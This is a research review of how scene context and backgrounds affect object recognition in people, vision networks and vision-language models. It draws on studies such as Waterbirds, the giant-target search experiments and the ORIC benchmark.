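In *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Sarker and colleagues (2022) tested how well people can use context when a black patch completely hides an object. They replaced household items in a simulated home with unfamiliar shapes and showed people 40 short videos of the altered home. People then had to infer from the surroundings which shape was behind the patch. They did better than chance without any labels or feedback, and a second group given labels did only slightly better.

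Liu and colleagues found that neural networks trained largely on unlabelled images could also do this, and several did better than people. Those networks started from versions trained on labelled photographs, so labels played some part. But the results suggest that a network trained without labels could still learn which things go together.

### How the layers mix object and scene

A *convolutional network* computes each value in a layer from a small window of the layer below, often 3 × 3 positions. With windows of that size, a value in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 × 5, and one in the tenth on 21 × 21. *Pooling* merges neighbouring values, so the windows after it cover more of the picture. In the deepest layers, a value over a cow's head may depend on most of the picture. Many networks then average the values from all positions before choosing a label. If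 the cow fills a fifth of the picture, four-fifths of the positions in that average lie over scenery.

A Vision Transformer can mix distant parts of an image from its first layer. Its *attention* step computes a new set of numbers for each patch as a weighted average over all the patches:

new value of patch i = w(i,1) × v(1) + w(i,2) × v(2) + … + w(i,n) × v(n)

Here v(j) is the information from patch j, and the weights w(i,j) are positive and add up to 1. The network sets each weight by how well the two patches match, using a measure it learned in training. A patch of grass may have a tiny weight when the network updates a patch of cow, but the weight is never exactly zero.

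This mixing makes it hard to remove the background afterwards. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, using a test called Waterbirds. In 95% of its training pictures, water birds appear over water and land birds over land. The researchers gave a transformer the true outline of each bird. When they used the outline to remove the background before the network processed the picture, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 97.2%. When the network processed the whole picture first and they then discarded the background positions from its output, accuracy was 84.0%. Since the outlines were the same, the most likely explanation is that information about the background had already spread to the positions over the bird.

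Bersch and colleagues tracked how a Vision Transformer represented objects and their backgrounds through the last four of its twelve blocks of layers. They decoded each image patch to find whether it was closer to the object's class or the background's. In pictures that the network classified correctly, patches closer to the object's class became a clear majority only in the final block. In pictures it misclassified, the patches remained evenly split or more of them were closer to the background's class.

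In the errors where many patches still pointed to the right object, the network's running summary of the image moved toward the correct class until the second-to-last block. In the last block it moved away, and its closeness score for that class fell from about 48% to 23%. The correct class was typically the network's second choice. Bersch and colleagues found similar near misses in a transformer that averages its patches, so the problem isn't confined to one way of producing the summary. They did not establish what causes it.

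### Early measurements of background reliance

In the first of three influential experiments, Zhu, Xie and Yuille trained a network on backgrounds alone (*Object Recognition with and without Objects*, 2016). They took photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and blacked out the rectangle containing each object. They then trained AlexNet, an early deep network, on 289,031 of the resulting pictures. It classified 14.4% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

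To compare the network with people, they merged the classes into 127 broader ones:

| | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 41.7% | 18.4% |
| Object only | 75.3% | 81.3% |

The network was much better than people at using backgrounds, and people were somewhat better at recognizing objects. But the background comparison favoured the network, which had trained on a huge number of blacked-out pictures with the correct answers, while the volunteers knew only the list of classes. The black rectangle also reveals the object's size and proportions, which Xiao and colleagues later found can help. A network they trained only on objects against black still classified about 23% of background-only pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

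The experiment measured how much information backgrounds contain rather than how much of it an ordinary network uses. When Zhu and colleagues trained AlexNet on complete photographs, it classified only 3.8% of the blacked-out pictures correctly. Current networks seem to use more of the background. Bersch and colleagues painted over the object with plausible scenery, and six networks with ordinary training still averaged 13.3% accuracy. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object's. The two experiments removed the objects in different ways, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

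The second experiment tested a network on photographs from new places. The photographs came from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal sets them off, so each camera's background hardly changes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained the network on photographs from ten camera traps in the American Southwest and tested it on new photographs from those ten and from nine others in the region. It misclassified 19% of the animals at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Each camera recorded its own mix of species, so the background helped to predict the animal, but only at the familiar locations.

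Background explained only part of the rise in errors at new locations. When Beery and colleagues cropped the photographs to the animals, the error rates fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. The crops still contained a little background, and new locations also bring different lighting and viewing angles. The paper is better known for its picture of a cow on a beach. A commercial recognition service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for the beach photograph.

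Xiao and colleagues isolated the background's effect more cleanly in the third experiment. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. The backgrounds came from the same class in one set, so a fish might appear against water from another fish photograph, and from a random class in the other. Pasting leaves rough edges in both sets, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects what the background shows. This *background gap* was 13 to 22 percentage points for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

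Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made the network answer with the background's class. Few backgrounds were so misleading, but one insect background made the network label 52% of non-insect objects as insects. Backgrounds also helped the network. For about 35% of the original photographs, it was right about the complete picture but wrong when the background no longer matched.

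The stronger networks were better at using backgrounds but depended on them less. In one comparison of five networks, accuracy on background-only pictures rose from 15.7% for the weakest network to 20.6% for the strongest, while the gap fell from 13.6 points to 7.8.

The example of cows and camels shows how both can be true. Suppose the classifier learns to identify the animal's shape correctly 97% of the time instead of 90%. The shape now contributes log-odds of 3.48, more than the scene's 2.94, so the classifier follows the shape when the two conflict. Its accuracy on photographs with misleading scenes rises from zero to 97%. Better object recognition can therefore prevent context errors even if the classifier gives the scene as much weight as before, but only when the object is clear enough to recognize.

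### Depth, scale and data

Extra layers could hurt by spreading background information further across the image, or help by giving the network more steps in which to separate the object from the background. Aniraj and colleagues found that, on objects with random backgrounds, a convolutional network with 50 layers was right 84.6% of the time, and one from the same family with 152 layers was right 87.4% of the time. The improvement is fairly small, and the deeper network was also slightly better on the original photographs. It has more adjustable weights too, so the comparison doesn't show that depth itself made the difference. The late shift toward the object in Bersch and colleagues' transformer also suggests that separating the object from the background takes many layers.

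Larger models generally do better when the background is misleading. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large transformer version of CLIP correctly identified 91.9% of objects on random backgrounds, compared with 81.1% for a smaller convolutional version. The two models differ in design as well as size. *From What to How* (2025) compared several transformer versions of CLIP and found that the larger ones were consistently better at distinguishing real members of a class from images that merely shared features associated with it.

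More data has a less consistent effect. Xiao and colleagues used sixteen times as many training photographs without noticeably reducing the background gap. All the photographs came from the same source, so the added ones presumably repeated the same associations. Web data is more varied, but it has its own associations. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested a version of CLIP trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, which recognized 88% of water birds over water but 70% over land. A model with a different design, trained on only 12 million pairs, was less sensitive to the background.

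The table below compares older and newer networks on Xiao and colleagues' test. Its last column gives the error rate on random backgrounds divided by that on same-class backgrounds. DINOv2 is a transformer that was trained on a large collection of unlabelled photographs before its classifier was trained on the ImageNet labels.

| Network | Classes it learned | Right, same-class background | Right, random background | Gap (points) | Ratio of errors |
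|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of five in Xiao and colleagues | 1,000 | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| Strongest of five in Xiao and colleagues | 1,000 | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| 152-layer convolutional network in Aniraj and colleagues | 1,000 | 92.1% | 87.4% | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| DINOv2, medium size, in Aniraj and colleagues | 1,000 | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| DINOv2, large, in Aniraj and colleagues | 1,000 | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 | 2.2 |

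The newer networks have smaller gaps, but mainly because they make fewer errors of every kind. A random background multiplied the errors of the strongest network from 2020 by about 1.5 and those of the large DINOv2 by about 2.2. The benefit of broader training data seems to depend on the test. It did not give DINOv2 a smaller gap than the convolutional network, but on Waterbirds, Aniraj and colleagues found that DINOv2 with some further training beat every earlier method designed to reduce background reliance, while a transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet did not.

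*LeVLJEPA* (2026) found background gaps of between 11 and 12 points in three medium-sized transformers, each trained with a different objective on about 92 million pairs of web images and captions. These gaps are only a little smaller than the 13 to 22 points that Xiao and colleagues found in 2020 for networks trained on nine broad classes. This is the fairest comparison because the 2026 study used the same nine classes to train a simple classifier on top of each transformer, which was itself kept fixed.

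Real photographs avoid the artificiality of pasted pictures, but the animals in them can differ in more than their backgrounds. CounterAnimal compares wildlife photographs of animals in common settings, such as polar bears on snow, with photographs of the same species in less common ones, such as polar bears on dirt. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, 2024) used it to argue that CLIP models of many kinds learn to rely on backgrounds, and that larger models and higher-quality training data reduce the problem. The large CLIP model tested by Rubinstein and colleagues was 15 points less accurate in the less common settings. When they cut out the animals and placed them on gray, the difference was still 8.5 points. More than half of the difference therefore seems to come from the animals themselves being harder to recognize, perhaps because of their pose or distance.

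*DINOv3* (2025) reports that DINOv2's successor gained 13 points on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. The gain shows better recognition in hard conditions, but similar caution applies because it does not isolate the effect of the background.

In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) looked for backgrounds that are bad for networks in general. Li used half of a group of 40 classifiers to find the worst way to pair eight backgrounds with eight kinds of object, then tested the other half on new photographs. Average accuracy was 50.3% with random pairings and 43.7% with the worst one. Every classifier tested had a lower estimated accuracy with the worst pairing, and those that were weakest on ImageNet generally lost the most. The 15 trained only on ImageNet lost an average of 7.2 percentage points, while the five trained on additional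 data lost 4.6, but five is a small group and the two groups may differ in other ways.

Li's results also show that a background can impair recognition without making the object improbable. The two largest losses came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. In the collection that supplied the pictures, only 2% of the photographs with trucks also contained sea, but 37% of those with airplanes contained a building. A low contextual prior alone therefore does not easily explain the airplane errors. Li's building backgrounds were close-ups that filled the frame, unlike a terminal behind a parked plane, and their patterns may have interfered with the network's processing of the airplane's shape.

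Current models also differ in how much they rely on context. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measured this reliance in nine vision-language models, using only 100 images. The models that relied on context more tended to report absent objects more often on a separate test, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Six of the nine models share the same basic design, so they are not all independent cases. The method was much less successful at ranking models on ordinary images not selected to be misleading. For example, it placed one model third out of 30, but that model came 29th.

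## What happens when people and networks see the same out-of-place objects

Error rates for people and for networks usually come from experiments with different pictures and questions, so comparing them reveals little. A few research groups have avoided this problem by showing both the same pictures. Most of the networks they tested date from before 2025, and several from before 2020, so the results don't measure current systems. They are still the most direct evidence on whether context misleads people and networks in the same way.

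### When the surroundings help

*Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) describes ten experiments with 80 people each. The experiments used 2,259 images of 55 kinds of object from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. A box marked where the object would appear, then the picture appeared, usually for 200 ms, and the viewer typed one word to name the object. The researchers also tested networks on the pictures, including their own CATNet, which processes the object and the scene separately before combining them. The networks' task was easier in one respect, because they only had to choose among the 55 kinds.

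The first experiment compared the whole photograph with just the rectangle around the object. With only the rectangle, people correctly named 14% of the smallest objects, about one degree across (roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length), and 67% of the largest, about eight degrees across. Seeing the whole photograph made people 4.7 times as accurate on the smallest objects but only 1.1 times as accurate on the largest. CATNet became 2.5 and 1.05 times as accurate, respectively. People and CATNet both gained most from context when the object itself provided little evidence of what it was.

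Blurred surroundings still helped people. In images of 1,024 by 1,280 pixels, they did as well as with the original photograph until the blur spread each point over more than about eight pixels, and they lost the whole benefit only at 32. Cutting the scene into four pieces and shuffling them around the object made no difference. Using 16 or 64 pieces lowered people's accuracy, while CATNet lost accuracy only with 64. People did slightly worse with a background that had the right textures but nothing recognizable in it than with the bare rectangle. The benefit evidently came from what the surroundings contained and how they were arranged, since color and texture alone gave none.

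### Wrong scenes and the trouble with pasting

Zhang and colleagues then pasted each object into other photographs. Some came from the same class, so the new scene suited the object, and others came from a different class. In the unsuitable scenes, people and CATNet were both less accurate than with the bare rectangle, which showed almost no scene.

A skeptic could blame the pasting. A pasted object has unnatural edges, lighting from another photograph and often the wrong size for its new neighbors, any of which could make it harder to name. As in Xiao and colleagues' test, the suitable pasted scenes serve as a control, because they have the same defects. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, ran more networks on these pictures and published the results beside those for people. Averaging over the four object sizes gives this comparison:

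| | Original photograph | Pasted, scene fits | Pasted, scene does not fit | Rectangle only | Cost of the wrong scene (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.6% | 51.0% | 31.5% | 47.1% | 19.5 | 0.24 |
| CRTNet | 78.3% | 75.1% | 42.3% | 58.4% | 32.8 | 0.28 |
| CATNet | 61.3% | 56.5% | 21.7% | 35.5% | 34.8 | 0.45 |
| Faster R-CNN | 51.5% | 38.9% | 30.0% | 32.8% | 8.9 | 0.13 |
| DenseNet | 50.1% | 45.5% | 42.5% | 50.2% | 3.0 | 0.03 |

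Bomatter and colleagues built CRTNet, which, like CATNet, has separate streams for object and scene. Faster R-CNN is an object detector, a program that draws labeled boxes around the things in a picture, but here the researchers gave it the object's location. DenseNet received only the object and a few pixels around it.

The cost of the wrong scene is the difference between the two pasted conditions. The last column adjusts it for overall accuracy, using an index that *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024) defines for comparing networks with people:

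index = (accuracy in fitting scenes − accuracy in unfitting scenes) / (their sum)

An index of 0 means the scene made no difference, and an index of 1 means the viewer got every object in an unfitting scene wrong.

People lost 21.6 points when an object was pasted into a scene that suited it, slightly more than the further loss when the scene did not suit it. Pasting itself explains part of the first loss, but not all of it, because the original photographs also contained helpful details that the new scenes lacked. Including this loss reverses the comparison between people and the network CRTNet. From the original photographs to the unfitting pasted ones, people lost 41 points and CRTNet 36, which would suggest that people depend more on context. Between the two pasted conditions, people lost 20 and CRTNet 33, which suggests the opposite.

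The networks also differ more from one another than people differ from most of them. DenseNet was barely affected by a wrong scene because it received almost none of the scene. Without that context, it named only 13% of the smallest objects in the original photographs, compared with 56% for people and 50% for CRTNet. A claim that networks rely on context more than people do should therefore specify the network.

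### Breaking one rule at a time

A simulated home avoids pasting altogether, because the software draws the object and the room together. Bomatter and colleagues made 15,773 pictures this way, showing 36 kinds of household object in seven apartments, and recruited 400 people for each of their experiments. As before, people saw each picture for 200 ms and typed a name. In some pictures the object stood in its normal place, and in others a plain gray or speckled background replaced the room. The remaining pictures broke three of the relations on Biederman's list:

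- Gravity: the object floated 25 centimeters above its usual position.
- Co-occurrence: the object rested on a surface in an unlikely place, such as a microwave in a bathroom.
- Gravity and co-occurrence: the object hung in front of a wall, window or doorway in a room where it did not belong.
- Size: the object was two, three or four times its normal size.

Each violation made people less accurate, and the double violation made them much less accurate. For small objects, accuracy was slightly lower with floating alone than with a plain background, and much lower with the double violation. The size result is the most surprising, because an enlarged object is easier to make out and should have raised accuracy. Biederman's viewers also did worse when an object broke several relations at once. But the new double violation, unlike the single ones, moved objects to walls and windows, so the extra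 loss may partly reflect the new background.

CRTNet's accuracy changed in the same directions as people's. For small objects, it was less accurate with every type of violation than with a plain background. Across the twelve combinations of condition and object size, its accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.73 for Faster R-CNN and 0.36 for CATNet.

That high correlation is weak evidence that CRTNet uses context as people do, because a version of CRTNet that relied only on the cropped object had the same correlation with people, 0.89. Much of the agreement must come from the objects themselves. For example, small objects are hard for both people and the model.

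Drawn rooms are also an imperfect test, because they clearly don't look like the photographs the networks had learned from. Bomatter and colleagues therefore tested the networks on UnRel, a set of more than 1,000 real photographs of odd combinations, such as a dog riding a bike. CRTNet was only slightly less accurate on these than on ordinary photographs. The two sets contain different objects, and people did not take this test. Still, the small drop suggests that pictures made for experiments may exaggerate how much ordinary oddities reduce accuracy.

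### The giant toothbrush

People have done clearly worse than networks when an object is the wrong size for its scene. Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017), in *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, had 60 students search 42 computer-drawn scenes for a named object, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. The students had one second per scene and could move their eyes freely. Half the scenes contained the object. In a third of those, the researchers had enlarged it three- or fourfold but left it where it belonged, so a giant toothbrush lay by the sink.

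The students missed giant objects about 13 percentage points more often than normal ones. Their detection score, d′, was 2.09 for normal objects and 1.68 for giant ones. When the researchers enlarged the whole scene along with the object, the students found it almost every time, so its size on the screen was not the problem. The enlarged objects' appearance did not explain the misses either. A separate group of 105 people named the enlarged objects on a plain gray background, and for 30 of the 42 objects, more than 80% of the group recognized the object. The students still missed 29% of the giant versions of those 30 objects, compared with 16% of the normal versions.

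Students who missed the object had often looked straight at it. When students' eyes landed on or near the target, they still missed it 24% of the time if it was giant and 12% of the time if it was normal. This resembles the case of the radiologists who looked at a gorilla and did not report it, except that the students were searching for the object they missed.

Eckstein and colleagues ran three detectors, Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and YOLO, on 12 of the scenes and 31 similar ones. The probability that the detectors gave to the target did not fall when it was giant, so they showed no sign of the weakness seen in people. The test covered only the few kinds of target that the detectors had learned, such as toothbrushes and parking meters, and it measured average probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers.

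The researchers argue that people's misses are a side effect of a useful strategy. A person looking for a phone can dismiss a keyboard at once because it is far too big. Faster R-CNN gave a probability of 0.5 that a keyboard near someone's hand was a cell phone, although the keyboard was five times the size of the hand. Sixty more people saw ten photographs for one second each, including five chosen because the detector had failed on them, and they rarely made its mistakes. Because of that selection, the results can't be used to estimate how often the detector fails. They do show that a detector can pass the giant toothbrush test by ignoring size information that helps people avoid other mistakes.

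Suppose someone searches 1,000 rooms, of which 100 contain an oversized lookalike and one contains a giant version of the real target. If judging by shape alone means accepting half of the lookalikes, then rejecting everything of the wrong size prevents 50 false alarms but misses the giant target. This tradeoff is worthwhile when a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

The experiment doesn't show whether the students saw the giant objects less well or merely required more evidence before accepting them. Both values of d′ use the same false reports, which came from scenes without any giant objects. Hollingworth and Henderson had raised a similar objection to Biederman's calculation. The experiment would have needed giant lookalikes among the drawn scenes to distinguish between these explanations. Both are compatible with a prior on size, which is how Eckstein and colleagues interpret the effect.

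Bomatter and colleagues found that CRTNet performed worse when objects were enlarged, so wrong sizes do affect some networks. CRTNet is designed to compare the object with the scene, whereas the three detectors from 2017 had no step that checked an object's size against its neighbors.

### The elephant in the living room

An out-of-place object can also disrupt a network's detection of other objects in the scene. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. The detector missed the elephant in many positions and labeled it a chair in one. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the picture, and changed a chair's label to "couch." Biederman's viewers did not show this side effect with the hydrant in the kitchen.

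To measure the disturbance, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. At each position, they compared the detector's boxes for the original objects before and after the pasting. They counted a position as disturbed if the average overlap between matching boxes fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the pasted object disturbed 20.6% of positions. When they kept only the positions where it covered none of the original objects, the figure was 4.5%. Most of the disturbance therefore came from covering the original objects, which would make them harder for anyone to recognize. The 4.5% is more surprising, because the detector's output changed for objects that were still in plain view. These figures cover only the original objects and don't measure how often the detector missed the pasted one.

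Unfamiliar combinations of objects cannot fully explain the errors. Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to new positions within the same photograph, so that everything in the picture belonged together, and the detector still made new errors. It labeled a copied cow's foot as a remote control when the foot was near a television. Context seems to have caused that error, but copying leaves the same sharp edges as pasting, and the study did not control for them.

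The researchers suspect that the main cause is feature interference, in which the surroundings alter the evidence about the object itself. They demonstrated it with a partly hidden cat that another detector, YOLOv3, had labeled a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box did not correct the label, but also blacking out the other pixels inside the box changed it to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label changed to "dog". Noise carries no information about which animals live where, so a contextual prior can't explain the final error.

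The way detectors filter overlapping boxes may also contribute. They usually propose many and keep only the most confident one in each cluster. If a pasted object hides that box, a previously discarded box may reappear with a different label and may in turn displace a third. This chain could affect the detection of an object well away from the elephant without any reasoning about scenes.

### The same errors on the same pictures

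Two viewers can have the same average accuracy and still fail on different pictures. *The Impact of Scene Context on Visual Object Recognition* (Zafer, 2024) describes an experiment that allows a picture-by-picture comparison. The researchers took 60 gray photographs of ten kinds of object and made ten versions of each, for a total of 600. One version was the original. Others put the object in the wrong scene, removed, blurred or shuffled the scene, or replaced the scene with texture. One replaced the object with a blank silhouette. Viewers saw each picture for 100 ms and then chose which of two objects it had contained, so guessing would be right half the time.

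The viewers were 309 people and two macaque monkeys. The monkeys had first practiced on ordinary photographs, 160 for each kind of object. Overall, people were right 71% of the time and the monkeys 69%. Compared with the original photographs, the wrong scene lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points for people and 10.4 for the monkeys. These are large losses on a test where guessing scores 50%. The monkeys presumably knew little about airports or kitchens beyond what the training photographs contained, which suggests that seeing pictures is enough to produce the effect.

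One version tested the artefact objection by blurring the border between the object and the wrong scene. People did about as badly as with a sharp border, so hard edges did not explain their errors. But no version placed an object in a different scene that suited it. In Zhang and colleagues' pictures, that kind of pasting lowered performance by itself, so some of the 13 points may come from the pasting rather than the wrong scene.

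People recognized some objects better in an absurd setting than in the original one, perhaps because those objects stood out more. People's accuracy correlated with monkeys' at 0.83 across the ten versions but only at 0.63 across the 600 individual pictures.

The same laboratory ran 18 networks on the pictures, ranging from AlexNet to transformers. It asked how much of the pattern common to people and monkeys each network could account for:

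share explained = (R² − P²) / R²

R is the correlation between people and monkeys, and P is what remains of that correlation after subtracting what the network predicts. If R were 0.6 and P were 0.3, the network would explain 75% of the shared pattern.

Most of the networks accounted for the differences among the ten versions, but this test is easy to pass, since a simple classifier that used only the raw brightness of each pixel also passed it. On individual pictures, the pixel classifier failed. More accurate networks explained more of the pattern that people and monkeys shared, but none of the 18 explained more than 70% of it, even though they had learned from far more photographs than the monkeys had. The networks missed something about how a particular object and a particular background interact.

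### Who loses more, and who recovers

In most direct comparisons, a misleading scene reduces people's accuracy less than it reduces networks' accuracy. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* reports a test of VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, on pictures that psychologists had already shown to people, such as a hatchet in a forest and in a supermarket. The network's accuracy fell by 27 percentage points in unfitting scenes, or by 20 if any of its top five guesses could count as correct. People's accuracy fell by 14 points in Davenport and Potter's experiment and by 13 in a later one by another group. Davenport and Potter's viewers had little advantage over the network, since they saw each picture for only 80 ms.

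*Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* compared people with seven networks that had between 6 and 152 layers. Both did better when the background suited the object, and adding layers did not remove this effect. A 2026 study, *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, compared whole scenes with pictures cropped closely around the object. Both people and models were less accurate on whole scenes, but people's accuracy fell less. Whole scenes also contain clutter and require the viewer to work out which object matters, so misleading context alone does not explain this gap.

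The larger advantage for people may be time. Zhang and colleagues varied how long viewers saw a picture and found almost no difference between 50 and 200 ms unless a mask followed the picture. A mask after 50 or 100 ms reduced the benefit of the surroundings but did not affect people who had seen only the rectangle. A mask after 200 ms did no harm. The brain therefore seems to need a little longer to use the scene than to read the object, though still only a fraction of a second. These tests used helpful scenes, so they don't show how long it takes to overcome a misleading one.

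The nearest evidence on recovery involves objects in strange poses rather than strange places. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) found that people who saw a picture for 40 ms made errors on oddly turned objects, as networks did, but still named 90% of upright ones. When people could look for as long as they liked, they took about two seconds on average to answer. Their hurried errors differed from the networks' because people relied more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details. An upside-down chair is hard to recognize because the chair itself looks unusual, so the result may not carry over to a chair in the wrong room.

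Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* similarly explains the elephant by saying that people can tell when a scene is confusing and look again. Rosenfeld and colleagues did not test people, so their study can't confirm this, but they suggest a mechanism in which a first pass through the visual system picks out the dominant signal and then suppresses its surroundings before a second pass.

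More computation alone is not enough to recognize out-of-place objects. CATNet revises its answer in repeated steps, yet Zhang and colleagues found that it was no more accurate after the equivalent of 200 ms than after 50 ms. People also fail to recover when they settle on the wrong expectation. Eckstein's students failed even though they had a full second and were looking at the toothbrush.

The students improved with practice. In the last of five short blocks of trials, the gap in performance between giant and normal objects shrank, although nobody had warned them that sizes might be wrong. After seeing a few giant objects, they apparently began to allow for more. The detectors that Eckstein and colleagues tested had stopped learning when their training ended, so seeing giant objects during the test would not have changed how they responded to later ones.

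## How vision-language models miss the unexpected and report the expected

Most of the networks in those comparisons learned only from pictures. A vision-language model also learns from huge amounts of text, which gives it a second source of expectations. Some expectations depend on the visible scene, such as that a train is unlikely in an office. But dogs normally have four legs whatever the scene, and a model can learn that from text alone.

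### From image patches to words

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) studied two such models, LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL3.5, in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*. Both models combine pictures and text in much the same way. In LLaVA, a vision network divides a picture of 336 × 336 pixels into a grid of 24 × 24 patches and produces a list of numbers for each patch. A small connecting network then converts each list into the format that a language model uses for words, producing 576 *image tokens* per picture.

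The language model processes the image tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence. Its attention layers pass information between them, so the word "train" in a question can draw on patches that might show a train and on patches that show desks. The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects a token, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

InternVL starts with a finer grid of 32 × 32 patches but merges each block of four, which leaves 256 tokens. An object that fills 1% of a picture therefore gets about six tokens in LLaVA and fewer than three in InternVL. The other 99% of the tokens represent its surroundings. Even the object's tokens contain some information about the scene, because the vision network mixes information across patches.

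The language model's weights contribute stored knowledge whatever the picture shows. To measure one part of this knowledge, Vilas and colleagues tested the language models from which LLaVA and InternVL were built. They gave each model the name of an object, without a picture, and asked which of eight kinds of scene the object came from. LLaVA's language model chose a kind of scene in which the object really occurs in 79% of cases, and InternVL's did so in 94%. Text alone had taught the models much about which objects occur in which scenes.

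### Unlikely objects and likely absences

ORIC, the test in which GPT-5 overlooked a train in an office, has 2,000 yes-or-no questions about 1,000 everyday photographs from COCO. Half are about an object that is present but unlikely for the scene, and half are about one that is likely but absent.

To find unlikely objects, Li and colleagues rank the kinds of object in a photograph by the area they cover and split the list in half. They give GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the picture, and ask whether a particular smaller object is there too. If GPT-5 answers no, that object becomes a candidate for a question.

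A different method produces questions about objects that are expected in a scene but absent from it. A program finds a second photograph that closely resembles the first, and CLIP scores how well sentences such as "an image contains an oven" match the second photograph. The best-scoring objects that the first photograph lacks become questions, so a kitchen without an oven tends to produce a question about an oven.

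Li and colleagues checked 300 questions by hand and found errors in only six. But they rated the conflict between object and scene as strong in 169 and borderline in 125, so over 40% of those questions involve only a mild surprise. In the worked example of their method, the unlikely objects are an apple, a banana and an orange. GPT-5 may answer no simply because any particular small object is improbable, even in a scene that suits it.

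### A dramatic pilot and a smaller effect

Before building the full test, Li and colleagues ran a pilot based on POPE, a 2023 test that also asks whether a named object is in a photograph. They took 25 POPE questions whose correct answer was yes and 25 whose correct answer was no, then changed the object in each question while keeping the picture and the answer the same. A question about a bat on a baseball field became one about a vehicle, and a question about a truck in a field with a cow became one about a sheep.

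They scored the answers with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with *recall* (the share of present objects that the model reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is the average of the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers, so guessing scores about 50. Four models scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the changed ones.

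A score of 60 on 50 questions means about 30 right answers, and someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about one time in ten. The margin of error, about 14 points in either direction, is too small to explain a drop of nearly 40 points, but the choice of questions could explain much of it. The same four models scored only 87 to 89 on the whole of POPE, so the 50 original questions were unusually easy, and the researchers wrote the replacements by hand. Li and colleagues argue that the visual difficulty cannot have changed because the pictures were identical, but the new questions asked about different objects, and a vehicle beyond a baseball field may be smaller or better hidden than a bat.

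The full test gave a much smaller drop. This table shows six of the 18 vision-language models, plus two object detectors that accept any object name as input:

| Model | Present objects missed | Absent objects reported | F1 on ORIC | F1 on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% | 15% | 79.6 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 13% | 78.6 | 88.6 |
| InternVL3-9B | 28% | 18% | 76.9 | 88.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 18% | 31% | 74.8 | 87.0 |
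| Emu3-Chat | 51% | 18% | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| GLM-4v-9B | 62% | 8% | 62.0 | 83.9 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 8% | 45% | 72.5 | 85.0 |
| OWLv2 (detector) | 37% | 19% | 72.0 | 86.5 |

The 13% for GPT-5 is calculated from the model's overall recall and its share of "yes" answers. The paper's separate figure for absent objects implies 11%, but it is not used here because it doesn't match the paper's other totals.

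The best two models scored 8 to 10 points lower than they had on POPE. Emu3-Chat had nearly matched them on POPE but dropped 22 points, a large weakness that the easier test had not revealed. The models also differed greatly in which kind of error they made more often. GLM-4v-9B missed most of the unlikely objects but rarely reported absent ones, while Grounding DINO found most of the unlikely objects but often reported absent ones.

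GPT-5 was at a disadvantage because the present objects were ones that its own text-based guesses had marked as unlikely. The other models were tested on the same objects, but their own guesses might have differed. GPT-5 scored one point lower than Qwen3-VL-8B, but this doesn't show that it is worse at seeing unexpected objects.

### How much of the drop is due to size

ORIC takes its present objects from the smaller half of each scene, so a model might miss them because they are small. About 45% of them count as small, compared with 28% in POPE, and only 14% count as large, compared with 37%. Li and colleagues report how many objects of each size four models found on both tests. With those figures, one can calculate how many objects a model would have found on POPE if POPE's objects had come in ORIC's mix of sizes:

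| Model | Found on POPE | Found on POPE with ORIC's sizes | Found on ORIC | Drop due to size mix (points) | Remaining drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5% | 86.3% | 75.3% | 3.2 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5 | 87.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 3.1 | 13.0 |
| InternVL3-9B | 90.4% | 87.6% | 72.6% | 2.8 | 15.0 |
| Emu3-Chat | 82.4% | 77.1% | 50.8% | 5.3 | 26.4 |

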